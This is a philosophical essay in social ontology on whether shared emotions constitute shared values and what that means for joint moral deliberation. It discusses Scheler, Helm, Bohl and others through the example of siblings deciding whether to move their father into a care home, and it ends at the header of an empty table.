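# Shared Emotions, Shared Values and Joint Moral Deliberation

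## What it would mean for shared emotions to constitute shared values

People who share a value tend to share feelings about it. Colleagues who prize honesty are indignant together when one of them fakes a result, and a congregation grieves together when its church burns down. Some philosophers make the constitutive claim that shared emotions are part of what sharing a value is. On this view, people who agreed about what was good but felt nothing together about it would not yet share a value. Bennett Helm, for example, holds that patterns of emotion constitute both personal and shared values. Others accept that shared feelings and shared values go together, but think the feelings help to produce the value, result from it, or are only evidence of it. The dispute belongs to social ontology, the branch of philosophy concerned with what makes several people a "we". It also matters to ethics,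 since people often have to work out together what they ought to do.

Suppose a brother and sister, Tom and Mara, must decide whether to move their father, who has dementia, into a care home he once refused. Both say that his dignity matters. The plan fills Mara with guilt and alarm. Tom may feel the same, or he may feel relieved. What they have said is compatible with either reaction, so it leaves open whether they share a value or only use the same word for one.

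### Being valuable, holding a value, holding it together

Tappolet and Rossi (2015), in *What is value?*, note that people use the word "value" sometimes for what they deem good, such as knowledge or justice, and sometimes for the ideals that guide a person, as when someone's friends list integrity among her values. Dignity may be valuable in the first sense whether or not Tom cares about it, but the second sense describes the person, so dignity is one of Tom's values only if he cares about it as something worth living by.

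The claim that shared emotions constitute shared values is about what it is for people to hold a value together. Value realists, who think things are good independently of what anyone feels, can accept it, and so can simple subjectivists, who think things are good only because someone approves of them. De Vecchi (2015), in *The Plural Subject Approach to Social Ontology and the Sharing Values Issue*, follows the phenomenologist Max Scheler in holding that values exist whatever anyone thinks or feels. But she also thinks that people feel a value together, in the full sense, only when their feelings depend on and regulate one another.

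Valuing something also differs from believing it valuable. *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (Kubala 2017) takes an example from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in which a person judges the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally invested in them. This is not irrational, since, as Kubala points out, people can judge any number of things good but have limited time and feeling to give them. He argues that someone can also value a thing without believing it valuable. A person might follow a trashy television show and find sadness the right response to its cancellation, yet still refuse to call the show good. This second case is more contentious, and few people guide their lives by a television show. The saga case is the worrying one for Mara, because Tom may believe that dignity is valuable without being emotionally invested in it.

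What would he need besides the belief? Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing, which Kubala sets out in order to amend it, has four conditions. The person

- believes that the thing is good or worthy,
- is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the circumstances,
- tends to experience those emotions as appropriate, and
- tends to treat considerations about the thing as reasons when deciding what to do.

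Kubala drops the belief condition and keeps the rest, so both philosophers treat emotion as part of how a single person values something. It doesn't follow that sharing a value must involve sharing an emotion. Mara and Tom could each meet all four conditions while living in separate cities and knowing nothing of each other's minds. They would then have the same value without holding it jointly as their own.

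Mutual knowledge does not obviously make a value shared either. Mara and Tom might each know that the other cares and still regard the matter as private. De Vecchi holds that feeling a value together is more than several individual experiences plus mutual knowledge. Szanto, in *Why Should We Give a Damn?*, makes a similar point about emotions, that two people may be furious at the same politician over the same racist remarks without sharing their anger. People share an emotion when they feel it together and each person's feeling depends on the other's, though theories differ over what sort of dependence is enough.

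So the constitutive claim needs its own argument, beyond the case for emotion in individual valuing. A critic could accept Scheffler's account of both Mara and Tom and still say that something other than feeling joins them, such as a commitment they made together and that neither can cancel alone.

### Constitution, cause, effect and evidence

Suppose someone plays C, E and G together on a piano, and a C major chord sounds. Her fingers on the keys cause the chord. A window pane buzzes as an effect of it, and a tuning app displays the names of the notes, which is evidence that the chord is C major. The notes, by contrast, constitute the chord, which consists in their sounding together. There would still be a C major chord if a machine struck the keys or someone switched off the app, but not if the E were missing. The notes and the chord also occur at the same time, whereas a cause might come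 before its effect.

The piano example makes constitution look easier to detect than it is. Removing something and seeing what remains is a good test of what a thing can do without, but a poor test of what it consists in, because some things always occur together although neither is part of the other. A triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, yet "equilateral" means only that the sides are equal. Similarly, even if people who share a value always share emotions about it, the constitutive claim could still be false. Its defenders have to show that the emotions help explain what sharing a value is.

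They also have to say which emotions they mean. In *Emotion, Philosophical Issues about*, Deonna, Tappolet and Teroni distinguish emotional episodes, which begin, rise and fade, from emotional dispositions, which last. A man can be angry with his father, in the sense of being prone to anger at him, while thinking happily about his mother. Mara and Tom still share a value when they are asleep, so the claim has to be about a lasting pattern that includes both standing tendencies to feel and the feelings that occasions bring out, rather than a single evening's guilt.

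This raises the question of whether a disposition is nothing more than its episodes, or whether the episodes depend on the disposition for being what they are. Deonna and colleagues leave this unsettled for emotions in general. If the second view is right, and if Mara and Tom's shared value is a shared disposition to care, then each pang of guilt they feel together seems to be like the buzzing window, an effect of the value and good evidence of it, but not part of it. A defender of the constitutive claim needs to answer this objection, and could do so by giving priority to neither the episodes nor the disposition.

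### Three strengths of the claim

In its strongest form, the claim is that sharing a value is identical to having a certain pattern of shared emotions, just as a C major chord is nothing more than C, E and G sounding together. Rossi et al. defend an identity thesis about individuals, on which valuing something is having a particular sentiment toward it. Because the claim about shared values is also an identity, it would be false if people could share a value without the pattern of emotions, or have the pattern without sharing the value.

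Suppose that Mara and Tom feel guilty together whenever the move comes up, and that both attribute the guilt to a childhood rule that families do not use care homes. Neither believes in the rule any longer or gives the guilt any weight. They seem to share an emotion without a corresponding shared value. The defender will answer that the case includes too few emotions. A full pattern would include hope, relief, pride and regret across many situations, and people who had all of that would hardly dismiss their guilt as left over from childhood. This is a fair answer, but if the pattern counts only when people take their feelings seriously as reasons, the account may depend on something besides emotion. It may also be circular. Szanto reports the view that people share an emotion only if they share the underlying concern, and a shared concern is already very close to a shared value.

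The more cautious necessary-part claim is that shared emotion is one thing that sharing a value requires, as E is one note of the chord. There can be other requirements, such as a judgement that the thing is good or a readiness to act for its sake. Leftover guilt doesn't refute this claim, because only a shared value without shared emotion would. Suppose Tom feels nothing about the move, or about anything else that touches his father's dignity, but still insists that the carers knock before they enter. He gives way when Mara shows him that some arrangement would humiliate their father, and he expects her to correct him, and herself, on the same ground. If this Tom and Mara hold the value together, the necessary-part claim is false.

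One such case, however rare, would be enough to refute the claim, because the claim is about what sharing a value is, not what usually happens when people share one. But it is hard to get both sides to accept the description of the case. A defender can reply that the pair merely agree and cooperate well, and a critic can reply that this is all sharing a value involves. The case has force only if there is some criterion for sharing a value that neither side has simply taken from a theory it favours.

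On the weakest reading, shared emotion is only the usual cause or the usual sign of shared values. A family might come to share a value through grieving together, or its grief might show an outsider that they already shared one. This is really a rival to the constitutive claim, and a strong one, because it predicts most of the same observations. An unfeeling Tom does not refute it, because "usual" allows exceptions, but evidence about frequency would. If people who feel together were no more likely to share values, shared emotion would be a poor sign of them. If the association disappeared among people who had known one another equally long, long acquaintance would be a better candidate for the cause. A good argument that shared emotion is a necessary part of shared values would also refute the claim, because it says that shared emotion is "only" a cause or sign.

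The claims differ in what Mara should conclude if she learns that Tom is calm about the move. If the cause-or-sign claim is right, she has some reason to doubt that he shares her values, but a long talk might reassure her. If the identity claim or the necessary-part claim is right, no talk, however sincere, could make up for a real absence of shared feeling. But one calm reaction is weak evidence of such an absence. Szanto observes that parents can share happiness over a child without being happy about the same aspect of the child's life or feeling it equally strongly. Similarly, Tom may be calm about the care home but still feel ashamed, as Mara does, when a visitor finds their father unwashed.

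### Joint moral deliberation

How Mara and Tom make their decision matters. Joint moral deliberation is reasoning together about what we ought to do, to reach an answer that each of us can hold as ours. They can phone the home to ask whether a nurse is on duty at night, so that question needs no deliberation. Xiromeriti (2025), in *What is Collective Deliberation?*, reserves the term for questions on which reasonable people are likely to disagree and which no independent check can settle. Mara and Tom face such a question when they ask whether the move would wrong a man who once refused it.

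If Mara and Tom read the same brochure, think it over separately and reach the same verdict by morning, they have deliberated at the same time but not together. Xiromeriti compares this to people who each react inwardly to the same public speech. Advice isn't joint deliberation either, because a friend who advises Mara exchanges reasons with her but leaves the decision to her. People who deliberate together can still take some things on trust. Jones and Schroeter (2014) defend a limited kind of deference within moral communities, and Mara can take Tom's word for how frightened their father was last night while Tom is still deliberating with her rather than advising her.

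Bargaining is harder to tell apart from deliberation, since it too can end in an agreement that both parties sought. Suppose Tom offers to pay for the home if Mara does the visiting. Each works out what the other is likely to accept. Xiromeriti, drawing on the philosopher Andrea Westlund, describes such reasoning as interdependent but not shared. In deliberation, a claim needs support from something that counts as a reason for the group. Westlund's *Deciding Together* describes deliberators who, out of a special concern for mutuality, jointly accept reasons as applying to them as a pair. Their decision need not be about a joint action. De Kenessey's dissertation, *Joint Practical Deliberation* (2017), includes decisions made together about what one party will do alone, so Tom and Mara could decide together that Tom will break the news.

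People who want an answer that each can hold as ours need more than a common verdict. Xiromeriti mentions a company board whose members all vote to raise wages, some to increase productivity and others from socialist conviction. She counts this as acting on a shared intention, and for a wage rise that may be all anyone needs. But if Mara came to favour the move for her father's safety and Tom to free up his own weekends, they could sign the forms together and still have no common answer about whether they were treating her father rightly.

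If the constitutive claim is right and shared emotion is a necessary part of sharing a value, then a brother and sister who feel nothing together about their father's dignity cannot reason from it as a value of theirs. They can only reason from two convictions that happen to match, and no argument will give them a shared value unless it also changes what they feel together. It would also matter whether Tom's guilt was a response to his father's situation or only a reflection of Mara's guilt. But joint deliberation might not require shared values. Xiromeriti points to parliaments, where deputies deliberate together even when they find one another's values repulsive. On her account, the common ground they need is a shared policy about which considerations to count, such as a health committee's policy of weighing medical reasons and leaving religious ones aside. Mara and Tom could adopt such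 a policy about dignity whatever either of them felt. If that is enough for them to reach an answer they can both hold as "ours", the constitutive claim could be true of shared values but have little bearing on joint moral deliberation. Otherwise, two people with excellent arguments but no shared feeling would lack something they need to decide together.

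## What makes an emotion shared

If Mara tells a friend that she and Tom "feel the same" about the care home, several things may have happened. They may have cried over it together. Tom may have noticed that she was upset and felt sorry for her, or noticed and felt nothing. Or he may have picked up the gloom in her house before he knew what it was about. Only crying over it together looks like a shared emotion, and the constitutive claim needs an account of what distinguishes it from the other cases.

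### Scheler's parents and their friend

Max Scheler drew these distinctions in *The Nature of Sympathy*, first published in 1913, and phenomenologists who write about shared emotion still start from one of his examples. A father and a mother stand beside the body of their dead child. According to Scheler, they feel the same sorrow in common, which is more than each feeling it and knowing that the other does too. A friend joins them and feels sorry for them. The friend's feeling is about the parents' sorrow, while the parents' sorrow is about the child and not about each other's sorrow.

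Scheler calls what the parents do "feeling with one another." The friend has fellow-feeling, which may be sincere and deep but responds to someone else's emotion and need not resemble it. For example, Szanto imagines someone who responds with affection and care to a couple's despair over their child's cancer, but is hopeful that the child will recover.

People can also understand what someone feels without feeling anything similar. Szanto's example is a police interrogator who reads a detainee's fear well but doesn't share it, and who enjoys provoking it because he hopes for incriminating evidence. He is a good counterexample to some philosophers' view that empathising with an emotion means reliving it, and so sharing it.

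Emotional contagion requires even less understanding. Suppose you walk into a bar where the customers have just watched an exciting match. The screen is already off, so you don't know what they are cheerful about, but their mood lifts yours, perhaps without anyone noticing that you came in. The psychologist Elaine Hatfield and her colleagues explain such cases by people's automatic tendency to mimic one another's facial expressions, voices and postures. According to *Max Scheler and Adam Smith on Sympathy*, Scheler saw contagion as typical of the mass movements then rising in Europe.

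### Sharing a value in each of these ways

De Vecchi applies Scheler's distinctions to values. Two artists who feel together the beauty of the work they are making share a value in the full sense. If one of them finds the work grotesque, and the other doesn't but sympathises with her, De Vecchi says they share a value only in the "I-mode", in which each person relates to the value separately, since the first artist may not know that the other sympathises. Even this weaker claim is doubtful, because the sympathetic artist is responding to her colleague, not to anything grotesque in the work. De Vecchi seems to concede something like this when she says that a person who grasps another's feeling shares a value only if they also come to feel that value personally.

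Grasping another person's feeling can lead someone to a value, though. Scheler observed that people often get a better sense of what is good in a work of art through another person's feeling for it, and so discover how narrow their own sensitivity was. Tom might see Mara wince when a carer talks over their father's head, and only then hear the condescension. If he begins to wince at such things himself, rather than just learning what upsets his sister, he has moved towards sharing her value.

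Two people can enjoy the sweetness of a cake only by cutting it up, so that each has less, whereas any number of people can enjoy the beauty of a painting without using it up. De Vecchi concludes that the less people have to divide a value in order to enjoy it, the more sharable it is. By this test, their father's savings could easily set Tom and Mara against each other, while his dignity need not. But we can use the test only to identify values that people could hold together, not to establish whether Mara and Tom do.

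Contagion can look like sharing a value. In De Vecchi's example, someone hates a population because her own people traditionally hate it, but she believes the hatred is her own and grounded in her. If many people are in this position, they all condemn the same outsiders equally strongly. De Vecchi calls the result a "pseudo-we", in which people merge with one another instead of remaining distinct individuals who feel something together.

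This "we" is false because the hater doesn't know how her feeling is connected to anyone else's. Its origin in a tradition can't be the only reason, since most people pick up honesty from their families too. She doesn't regard the others as people looking at the same thing, who might confirm or correct what she sees in it. Their hatred affects her much as the temperature of a room would. León, Szanto and Zahavi (2017) draw a similar contrast in *Emotional sharing and the extended mind*. In contagion, they argue, other people's states cause mine, but I experience the result as my own, not as ours. They allow that mimicry may make it easier for people to share emotions, and may come before sharing in a child's development. So a real "we" could begin in contagion, but the people involved would have to become aware of one another and of what their feelings were about.

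### One grief or two?

A bereaved mother might say "I grieve for our child", "as a parent, I grieve for our child" or "we grieve for our child". Szanto (2018), in *The Phenomenology of Shared Emotions*, uses sentences like these to show what is puzzling about shared emotions. In the first two, one person grieves, and she shares the child or the role of parent with the father, but in the third the grief seems to belong to two people. Scheler's wording is ambiguous, since he puts quotation marks around "same" when he says that the parents feel the same sorrow, but ends by calling the sorrow "one and identical".

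Hans Bernhard Schmid takes this literally, and holds that the parents have a single grief in which both take part. In *Merleau-Ponty on shared emotions and the joint ownership thesis*, Krueger (2013) defends a similar view of infants and their caregivers. His joint ownership thesis is that certain early experiences are "numerically single" although more than one person has them. A baby and her father, for example, can have one joy that belongs to both of them, rather than two matching joys.

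Bohl (2016), in *No Joint Ownership! Shared Emotions Are Social-relational Emotions*, sets out Krueger's argument in order to attack it. Krueger argues that very young infants can't direct their own attention, so their surroundings determine what they attend to. To become happy, a baby has to attend to something pleasant for long enough, and a happy caregiver holds her attention by smiling and playing. So the baby can have positive emotions only as part of a system that includes the caregiver. Krueger adds that a baby who can't yet regulate her feelings has little sense of where she ends and other people begin. He infers that the caregiver's joy is part of the baby's joy, and that the two of them jointly own one episode of joy.

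Bohl objects that even a tight causal connection doesn't make one thing part of another. Critics of the "extended mind", the view that a person's thinking can include things outside her body such as a notebook, call the assumption that it does the coupling-constitution fallacy. A caregiver who only pretends to be happy could probably make a baby happy too, and perhaps a cartoon could as well. Bohl reports seeing very young infants smile at *Teletubbies*. The Teletubbies feel no joy that a baby could jointly own, so Krueger would have to say that the baby's joy at the cartoon differs in kind from her joy with her father. It is simpler to say that the baby has her own joy in both cases.

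Philosophers still disagree about whether the extended mind thesis rests on a fallacy, so Bohl also argues that joint ownership fails even if the caregiver is part of the system that produces the baby's joy. A system can produce an experience without every part of the system having it. Activity in the insula, a region of the brain, produces disgust, but a disgusted person doesn't share her disgust with her insula. Similarly, most people can't tickle themselves, so it takes two people to produce the feeling, but only one of them feels it. If they tickle each other, each has a separate feeling. This seems to be her most damaging objection, because it doesn't depend on where the mind ends.

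Bohl also accuses Krueger of confusing the feeling that an experience is shared with its actually being shared. A baby may feel no boundary between herself and her father even though there is one. If anything, the baby's sense of merging is evidence against joint ownership, because her father does feel the boundary. Their experiences differ in structure, so it is hard to see how they could be one experience. Even if the father lost himself in the game and the two experiences became exactly alike, they would still be two experiences, like two copies of the same novel.

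León and colleagues reject the idea of a single emotion for a different reason. People's present feelings depend on what they have lived through, so Mara could have Tom's very experience only if she had lived his whole life, in the same order and with the same attention. She would then be Tom, and there would be nobody for her to share the experience with.

Schmid tries to allow for differences between people. After a successful symphony, he says, the composer may be exuberant, the oboist contented and a listener delighted. He holds that these feelings are parts of one joy, as the wheels and frame are parts of one bicycle. León and colleagues reply that this treats the joy as an object that people experience from different positions, whereas a joy is itself an experience. The reply works if Schmid means that each of them feels the whole joy in a different way. If he means only that their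 separate feelings make up a larger whole, he and his critics seem to disagree about little more than whether to call that whole "one emotion". Krueger's later writings support both sides. Szanto quotes him in 2014 doubting that all the members of a group have the numerically same emotion, and in 2016 describing one emotion that several participants realise together.

### How two emotions can belong together

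León and colleagues think that the parents have two griefs, each of which is partly what it is because of the other. They explain this through joint attention, using an example from the philosopher John Campbell. You are on a park bench watching a swan when a stranger sits down beside you. At first you both happen to be watching it, but after a few words you are watching it together. On Campbell's view, the stranger is now part of what makes up your experience. You experience her as someone looking with you, not as another thing to look at, like the swan. In the same way, the mother's experience includes the father as someone grieving with her. If he weren't, she would still grieve, but her grief would be different.

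León and colleagues give two conditions for sharing an emotion. One is that the people involved are aware of each other's feelings and of their own effect on them. Someone who watches the parents from a distance may also be sad about the child, but she doesn't share their grief if they don't know she is there. This awareness is not sufficient, because enemies can have it too. León and colleagues describe a sadistic attacker who takes pleasure in his victim's terror, which grows with his pleasure. Neither feeling could exist without the other, but it would be wrong to call them shared.

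Their other condition is integration, which requires that the emotions converge and that the people identify with each other enough to experience the emotion as "ours". They must still be aware of being different people, but if the difference is too prominent, they won't feel together. Their feelings don't have to match. If a neighbour greets you with a racial slur, you may be mortified while your friend is upset, and both reactions can be part of a shared anger. Integration also comes in degrees. Passers-by who exchange a smile over a street violinist share their delight for a moment, whereas old friends or a couple may see the whole situation in the same way.

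This account may also confuse causation with constitution. León and colleagues recognize the risk and answer that people who share an emotion are aware of each other in the experience itself, which doesn't happen in contagion. But I can be aware of someone without her being part of my experience. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, whose view they mention but don't adopt, thinks each person's state of mind in joint attention can be described without assuming that anyone else is actually attending.

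León and colleagues also allow that people can be wrong about whether they are sharing an emotion. Suppose Mara thinks she and Tom are grieving together on the phone, but Tom feels no grief and is only saying what he knows she needs to hear. Her grief could feel exactly as it would if he were sincere. If it is the same grief in both cases, then Tom's grief would not be part of hers even if he were sincere. León and colleagues can reply that her experience is different from the shared one, though she can't tell them apart. This is not absurd, since some philosophers say the same about seeing a lake and hallucinating one. But it resembles the division between two kinds of infant joy that Bohl thought Krueger would need, and it would be risky to rest a theory of shared values on it.

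Bohl's own account assumes less. She thinks that two emotions arise within a social relationship and influence each other. In her view, the people feel a sense of oneness if their relationship is the focus of both emotions. "Focus" is Helm's term for whatever the person cares about in the background that makes the emotion intelligible. For example, a father's fear about his daughter's flight makes sense because he cares about her. If you rescue me from a burning house, I may be grateful and you relieved, but we may both feel as we do because of the bond between us. Two people shouting at each other also influence each other's emotions, but they feel no sense of oneness.

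Bohl declines to give a fixed list of conditions, and thinks that where to apply the label "shared emotion" is more a matter of taste than a serious theoretical question. Her account fits the rescue example better than the deathbed one. The parents in Scheler's example care about their child, and it would be odd to say that the focus of their grief was their marriage.

### Why the constitutive claim can do without joint ownership

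On a simple picture of how emotion might constitute a shared value, two people literally own one emotion. Mara and Tom would share the value because they had one set of feelings about it. The objections to joint ownership count heavily against this picture, but they would refute the constitutive claim only if sharing an emotion had to mean owning a single episode. Sharing a value would then require something impossible, and nobody would ever have shared one. The claim doesn't have this consequence if a shared emotion can consist of two people's feelings, connected in the right way.

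The claim also doesn't depend much on whether the connection between the feelings is causal. In a game of chess, White's move helps to cause Black's reply. Neither move is part of the other, but both are part of the game. Similarly, Mara's shame might cause Tom's without being part of it, while both are part of their sharing a value. So the constitutive claim could still be true even if Bohl's objection worked against León and colleagues, and one person's feeling could never be part of another's.

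This shows only that the claim could be true. Chess players also cough, and one player's cough may prompt the other's, but the coughs are not part of the game. The rules of chess determine what counts as part of the game, and a defender of the constitutive claim has to find something comparable for Mara and Tom's feelings.

### What Mara and Tom would need

The account must also distinguish shared emotions from group-based emotions, which someone feels as a member of a group and in light of the group's concerns. In *Shared Emotions and Collective Affective Intentionality*, Thonhauser describes a football fan who reads about a new rule against fireworks in stadiums. She gets angry on behalf of the fans, although she has never used fireworks and finds them annoying. Thousands of fans could feel this group-based anger on the same morning, each reading alone, without sharing it. If they get angry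 together in the stadium, so that their feelings depend on one another, they may share an emotion. Thonhauser adds that they must experience the anger as something they are going through together, although nobody in a full stadium could keep track of everyone else.

Whether an emotion is shared also depends on why people feel it. Szanto pointed out that two people's anger at the same politician is not yet shared anger. He also cites the observation, made by some, that certain African-American communities rejoiced at Donald Trump's election, as did most white supremacists. These communities thought that racial injustice would at last come into plain view. The two groups had the same type of emotion about the same event, but the concerns behind their joy were opposed.

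Suppose, then, that Mara and Tom are sitting in their father's kitchen on the evening after their first visit to the home. They share an emotion about the move if they meet the following conditions:

1. Both of them feel something. It isn't enough that Tom judges the move to be a pity, or that he and Mara have agreed to regret it. (Gilbert, who thinks that people have a collective emotion when they jointly commit themselves to feeling it as a body, would disagree.)
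2. Their feelings are about the same thing and come from the same concern. Mara's guilt and Tom's sadness could both come from caring about their father's dignity. If Tom were dreading the fees, he might lie awake on the same nights as Mara, but not for the same reason.
3. Each of them is aware of what the other feels and of having some effect on it.
4. Their feelings depend on one another. When Tom recalls how their father joked with one of the nurses, Mara feels less guilty, and her relief makes him less sad. If each would have felt exactly the same alone, they are only feeling things side by side.
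5. Each experiences the feeling as ours, while knowing that they are two people. Tom is not just keeping his sister company in her grief, as Scheler's friend might, and he hasn't lost track of which feelings are his.

Mara and Tom don't have to feel the same thing, or feel it equally strongly, to share an emotion. They may share one even if Mara feels guilty and Tom feels relieved, provided that he is relieved because their father will be clean and safe, and that their feelings converge on some common sorrow or hope for him. They don't share one if Tom is relieved because he will have his weekends back.

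Not everyone would accept the condition about awareness. León and colleagues apply it to people who encounter each other, in person or at a distance, and allow for collective emotions among people who don't. In *Collective Emotions, Normativity and Empathy*, Szanto (2015) reads Edith Stein, a phenomenologist of Scheler's time, as holding that members of a group can share an emotion without being aware of one another's feelings at the time, as long as each feels it as a member and regards it as the group's. On this view, Mara could share her grief with Tom while they were in different cities and out of touch.

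Stein's view would suit the constitutive claim because values last for years, whereas shared emotions in the strict sense are, as Thonhauser says, brief and hard to achieve. But it makes a shared emotion harder to distinguish from the anger of the fan with her newspaper. A defender of the claim could instead treat the shared value as a lasting pattern and keep the strict condition for the individual episodes in it.

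The condition about concern is harder for the defender to accept, because it brings back the worry that the claim is circular. Thonhauser suggests that people who share a concern are more likely to share emotions, and that sharing emotions makes the concern more fully shared. This is plausible, but it is compatible with the view that shared emotions are only causes and effects of shared values. The constitutive claim also requires that neither the concern nor the emotions come first, because each is what it is only through the other. Thonhauser, following Helm, also accepts something close to this.

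## Helm's argument that patterns of emotion constitute shared values

Bennett Helm gives the most detailed argument for the constitutive claim in three books published between 2001 and 2017. As he explains in *About Me*, the research summary on his website, the books move from one person's values to those of friends, and then to those of communities whose members need not be close. The order matters because he first explains how one person cares about something and then extends that account to several people.

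### How one person cares about something

Helm thinks that emotions are felt evaluations. To be afraid of something, for example, just is to be pained by it as a danger. In *Constituting import*, a chapter of *Emotional Reason* (2001), he describes emotions in general as ways of being pleased when things go well or pained when they go badly. He rejects the view that fear is a belief that something is dangerous and a wish to get away from it, with a sinking feeling in the gut added on, because he thinks the feeling and the evaluation can't be separated.

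But well or badly for what? Helm uses the word "import" for the way something matters to a person who cares about it, and he tries to explain import through emotions. His example in a talk, The Table's *Can an Ethics of Care Be Objective?*, is his car. The argument for a single person goes roughly like this:

1. *An emotion has a target and a focus.* Helm worries about some children playing baseball in the street. The children are the target of his worry. The focus, in the sense that Bohl borrows from Helm, is his car.
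2. *An emotion commits a person to further emotions with the same focus.* If Helm is worried for his windshield, he ought to be relieved when the game ends without damage, and upset if a ball goes through the glass. If he worried all afternoon and then shrugged at the broken glass, we would wonder whether he had been worried about the car at all.
3. *These commitments form a pattern that extends to new cases.* Helm asks his audience how he ought to feel if a branch falls on the car. They can answer easily, although he hasn't mentioned branches before.
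4. *Caring about the car consists in having such a pattern of emotions reliably.* The car has import for Helm because his emotions hang together around it in this way.

Helm uses "ought" here to mean that relief would be a worried person's rational response, not just their usual one, much as someone who believes that every shop in town is shut ought to believe that the bakery is shut. People sometimes fail to draw such conclusions but still hold the original belief. Similarly, Helm could be too tired to feel relieved one evening and still care about his car. But if he never felt any of these emotions, he wouldn't care about it, even if he said he did.

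Helm contrasts people who care with "mere intentional systems", such as chess-playing computers. A chess computer pursues a goal and selects means to it, but it doesn't care about winning. Genuine agents, in his sense, do things because they find them worth doing. The contrast makes it plausible that caring is more than having a goal, but it doesn't yet show that emotions are what the computer lacks, since it presumably also lacks consciousness and any view about whether chess is worthwhile.

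Helm also thinks that judgement matters. According to Metapsychology's review of *Emotional Reason*, he holds that felt evaluations and evaluative judgements can together constitute practical rationality. When they conflict, a person may be able to slowly change her pattern of feelings, an ability he calls "freedom of the heart". So a defender of Helm can allow, as the necessary-part claim does, that Mara and Tom share the value partly by judging that dignity matters.

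Holding something as a value also takes more than caring about it. Few people would list a car among their values, even if losing it would upset them. For Helm, a person's values belong to the kind of life she finds worth living, and he explains them through pride and shame, which he calls "person-focused" emotions. If Mara is ashamed of having talked about her father as though he weren't in the room, her shame is mainly about herself and how she is living, and only indirectly about his dignity. Helm's *Personal Love and Intimacy* uses the same emotions to explain love. Someone who feels pride and shame on another person's behalf identifies with that person, as Mara does if she is ashamed for Tom when he is rude to a nurse.

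### From one person to several

Helm then argues that a pattern of emotions can extend across people:

5. *One person can care about another agent.* When Tom finally finds a part for his old motorbike, Mara is pleased for him, although motorbikes bore her.
6. *Emotional connections between people can make it the case that a group cares about something.* This is the thesis of Helm's paper "Plural Agents" (2008). What it is rational for one member to feel depends on what it is rational for the others to feel. He calls such a group a plural agent, and its members share both an end and the concern that makes them pursue it.
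7. *Friends can share values in this way, and not only cares.* In *Love, Friendship, and the Self* (2010), Helm calls friends who do so a plural person. They have a conception of the kind of life worth their living together, and partly through their connected emotions they can deliberate and make decisions about that life jointly.
8. *Larger communities can hold values and norms through their reactive attitudes.* *Communities of Respect* (2017) applies this to families, clubs, religious groups and political parties. In each case, a pattern of emotions such as resentment, gratitude and guilt makes the norms the community's own.

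The motorbike shows why Mara and Tom could care about each other without sharing a value. Tom is the focus of Mara's pleasure, and if he sold the bike she would stop thinking about spare parts. Their father's dignity has to matter to them differently, as part of their family's life.

Helm's term "subfocused" may help to describe this. Arruda, in a review of *Communities of Respect*, quotes him as saying that reactive attitudes are focused on a community and "subfocused" on some of its members or norms. Mara's shame might then have the family as its focus and her father's dignity as its subfocus. The distinction would also make Bohl's account of shared emotion less awkward. It is less odd to say that the focus of the bereaved parents' grief is their relationship if their child can be the subfocus.

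Extending the argument to several people creates a difficulty, though. If Helm worries about his car and then isn't relieved when it survives, the two reactions clash within one mind. If Mara worries about her father and Tom isn't relieved when her father settles in, neither is necessarily inconsistent. So it's unclear why their emotions should form one rational pattern rather than two that happen to differ. Helm's best answer draws on the reactive attitudes, because people who feel them make demands on one another.

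### Call and uptake

Helm thinks that by resenting someone who interrupts his talk, he calls on that person to feel guilty and on the rest of the audience to feel disapproval or even indignation. If he is grateful to the organiser of the conference, he calls on her to be pleased with what she has done and on everyone else to approve of her. The others take up the call if they respond with these emotions.

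According to *Respect and the Reactive Attitudes*, a chapter of *Communities of Respect*, a person's resentment is unwarranted, other things being equal, if other members of the community do not take up its call. This is because, in resenting the wrongdoer, she assumes that one of the community's norms binds him and that she has the authority to hold him to it. In *Responsibility, Authority, and the Bindingness of Norms*, Helm traces both the norm's binding force and her authority to a joint commitment among the community's members, which their reactive attitudes constitute.

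This authority extends only to members of the group. Helm's family all put their dishes in the dishwasher after dinner, and they hold one another responsible for doing so. They don't hold a visitor responsible if he leaves his plate on the table, because it is a family norm and he isn't part of the family.

According to Helm, if Tom feels nothing when Mara resents him for humiliating their father, he fails to respond to her as someone with the standing to hold him to account, even if he is consistent. The rational connection between their emotions depends on their respect for each other as members of the family.

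But suppose that Tom jokes at a birthday party about their father's incontinence, and Mara resents it, but nobody else in the family minds or says anything. Helm's condition about uptake suggests that her resentment is unwarranted. He also says that when others fail to feel what our resentment calls for, they fail, other things being equal, to treat us with respect, which suggests that Mara is right and the others are wrong. The two claims are compatible only if "other things being equal" greatly restricts the second. On the most sensible reading, whether Mara is right depends on the family's wider pattern of emotions. Her relatives' silence is a lapse if they would normally have been ashamed of such a joke, but if nobody in the family has ever objected to one, Mara is appealing to a norm that they don't have.

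This is a problem for people who want to change a family's norms, since the first person to resent an old insult will get little uptake. Helm describes gratitude as a commitment to a norm and an invitation to others to do the same, and we could perhaps understand a reformer's resentment in the same way. But if she is inviting the community to commit to a norm, the community doesn't have that norm yet. If her resentment is warranted, something other than the community's present pattern of emotions must warrant it.

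### McGeer on answering back

People often respond to resentment with something other than guilt, and Victoria McGeer's work on "co-reactive" attitudes describes what may happen next. Co-reactive people can respond to others' reactive attitudes with reactions of their own that show some grasp of what is being demanded of them. McGeer introduced the idea in the chapter *Co-reactive attitudes and the making of moral community* (2012) and set it out again in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism* (2014), while interpreting Strawson, the philosopher who named the reactive attitudes.

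Tom might be indignant when Mara confronts him about the joke. McGeer would count this as a normatively aware response, because he disputes whether he did wrong rather than treating her anger as a passing mood. McGeer notes that defensive indignation rarely satisfies either side, and suspects this is because people need to agree about the moral significance of what they do to one another. So the exchange tends to continue. Tom might explain himself, come to see why his sister was hurt, and apologise, after which she might forgive him. Forgiveness makes sense only at the end of a sequence like this, and resentment tends to last until it gets a suitable response.

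If McGeer is right, we can't judge uptake from a single evening. Tom's indignation may even be evidence that he shares the value, if he and Mara are quarrelling about whether the joke was humiliating and he takes it for granted that humiliating their father would be wrong. It would be more worrying if he agreed that the joke was humiliating but didn't care.

In *Scaffolding Agency* (2018), McGeer argues that reactive attitudes develop and sustain people's capacity to respond to moral reasons. She isn't defending the constitutive claim, however, and someone who thought that emotions only help to cause shared values could accept most of her argument. Quarrels like Tom and Mara's might lead families to share a value without being part of what sharing it is.

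### The pattern in Mara and Tom

The table below shows how the pattern might look in Mara and Tom's case. It lists some things that might happen after they make their decision, including one case in which they decide against the move. The last column gives what it would be rational for the other person to feel, on Helm's account, if the two share the value of their father's dignity, though that person might not actually feel it.

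| What happens | What one of them feels | What the other ought to feel |
|---|---|---|
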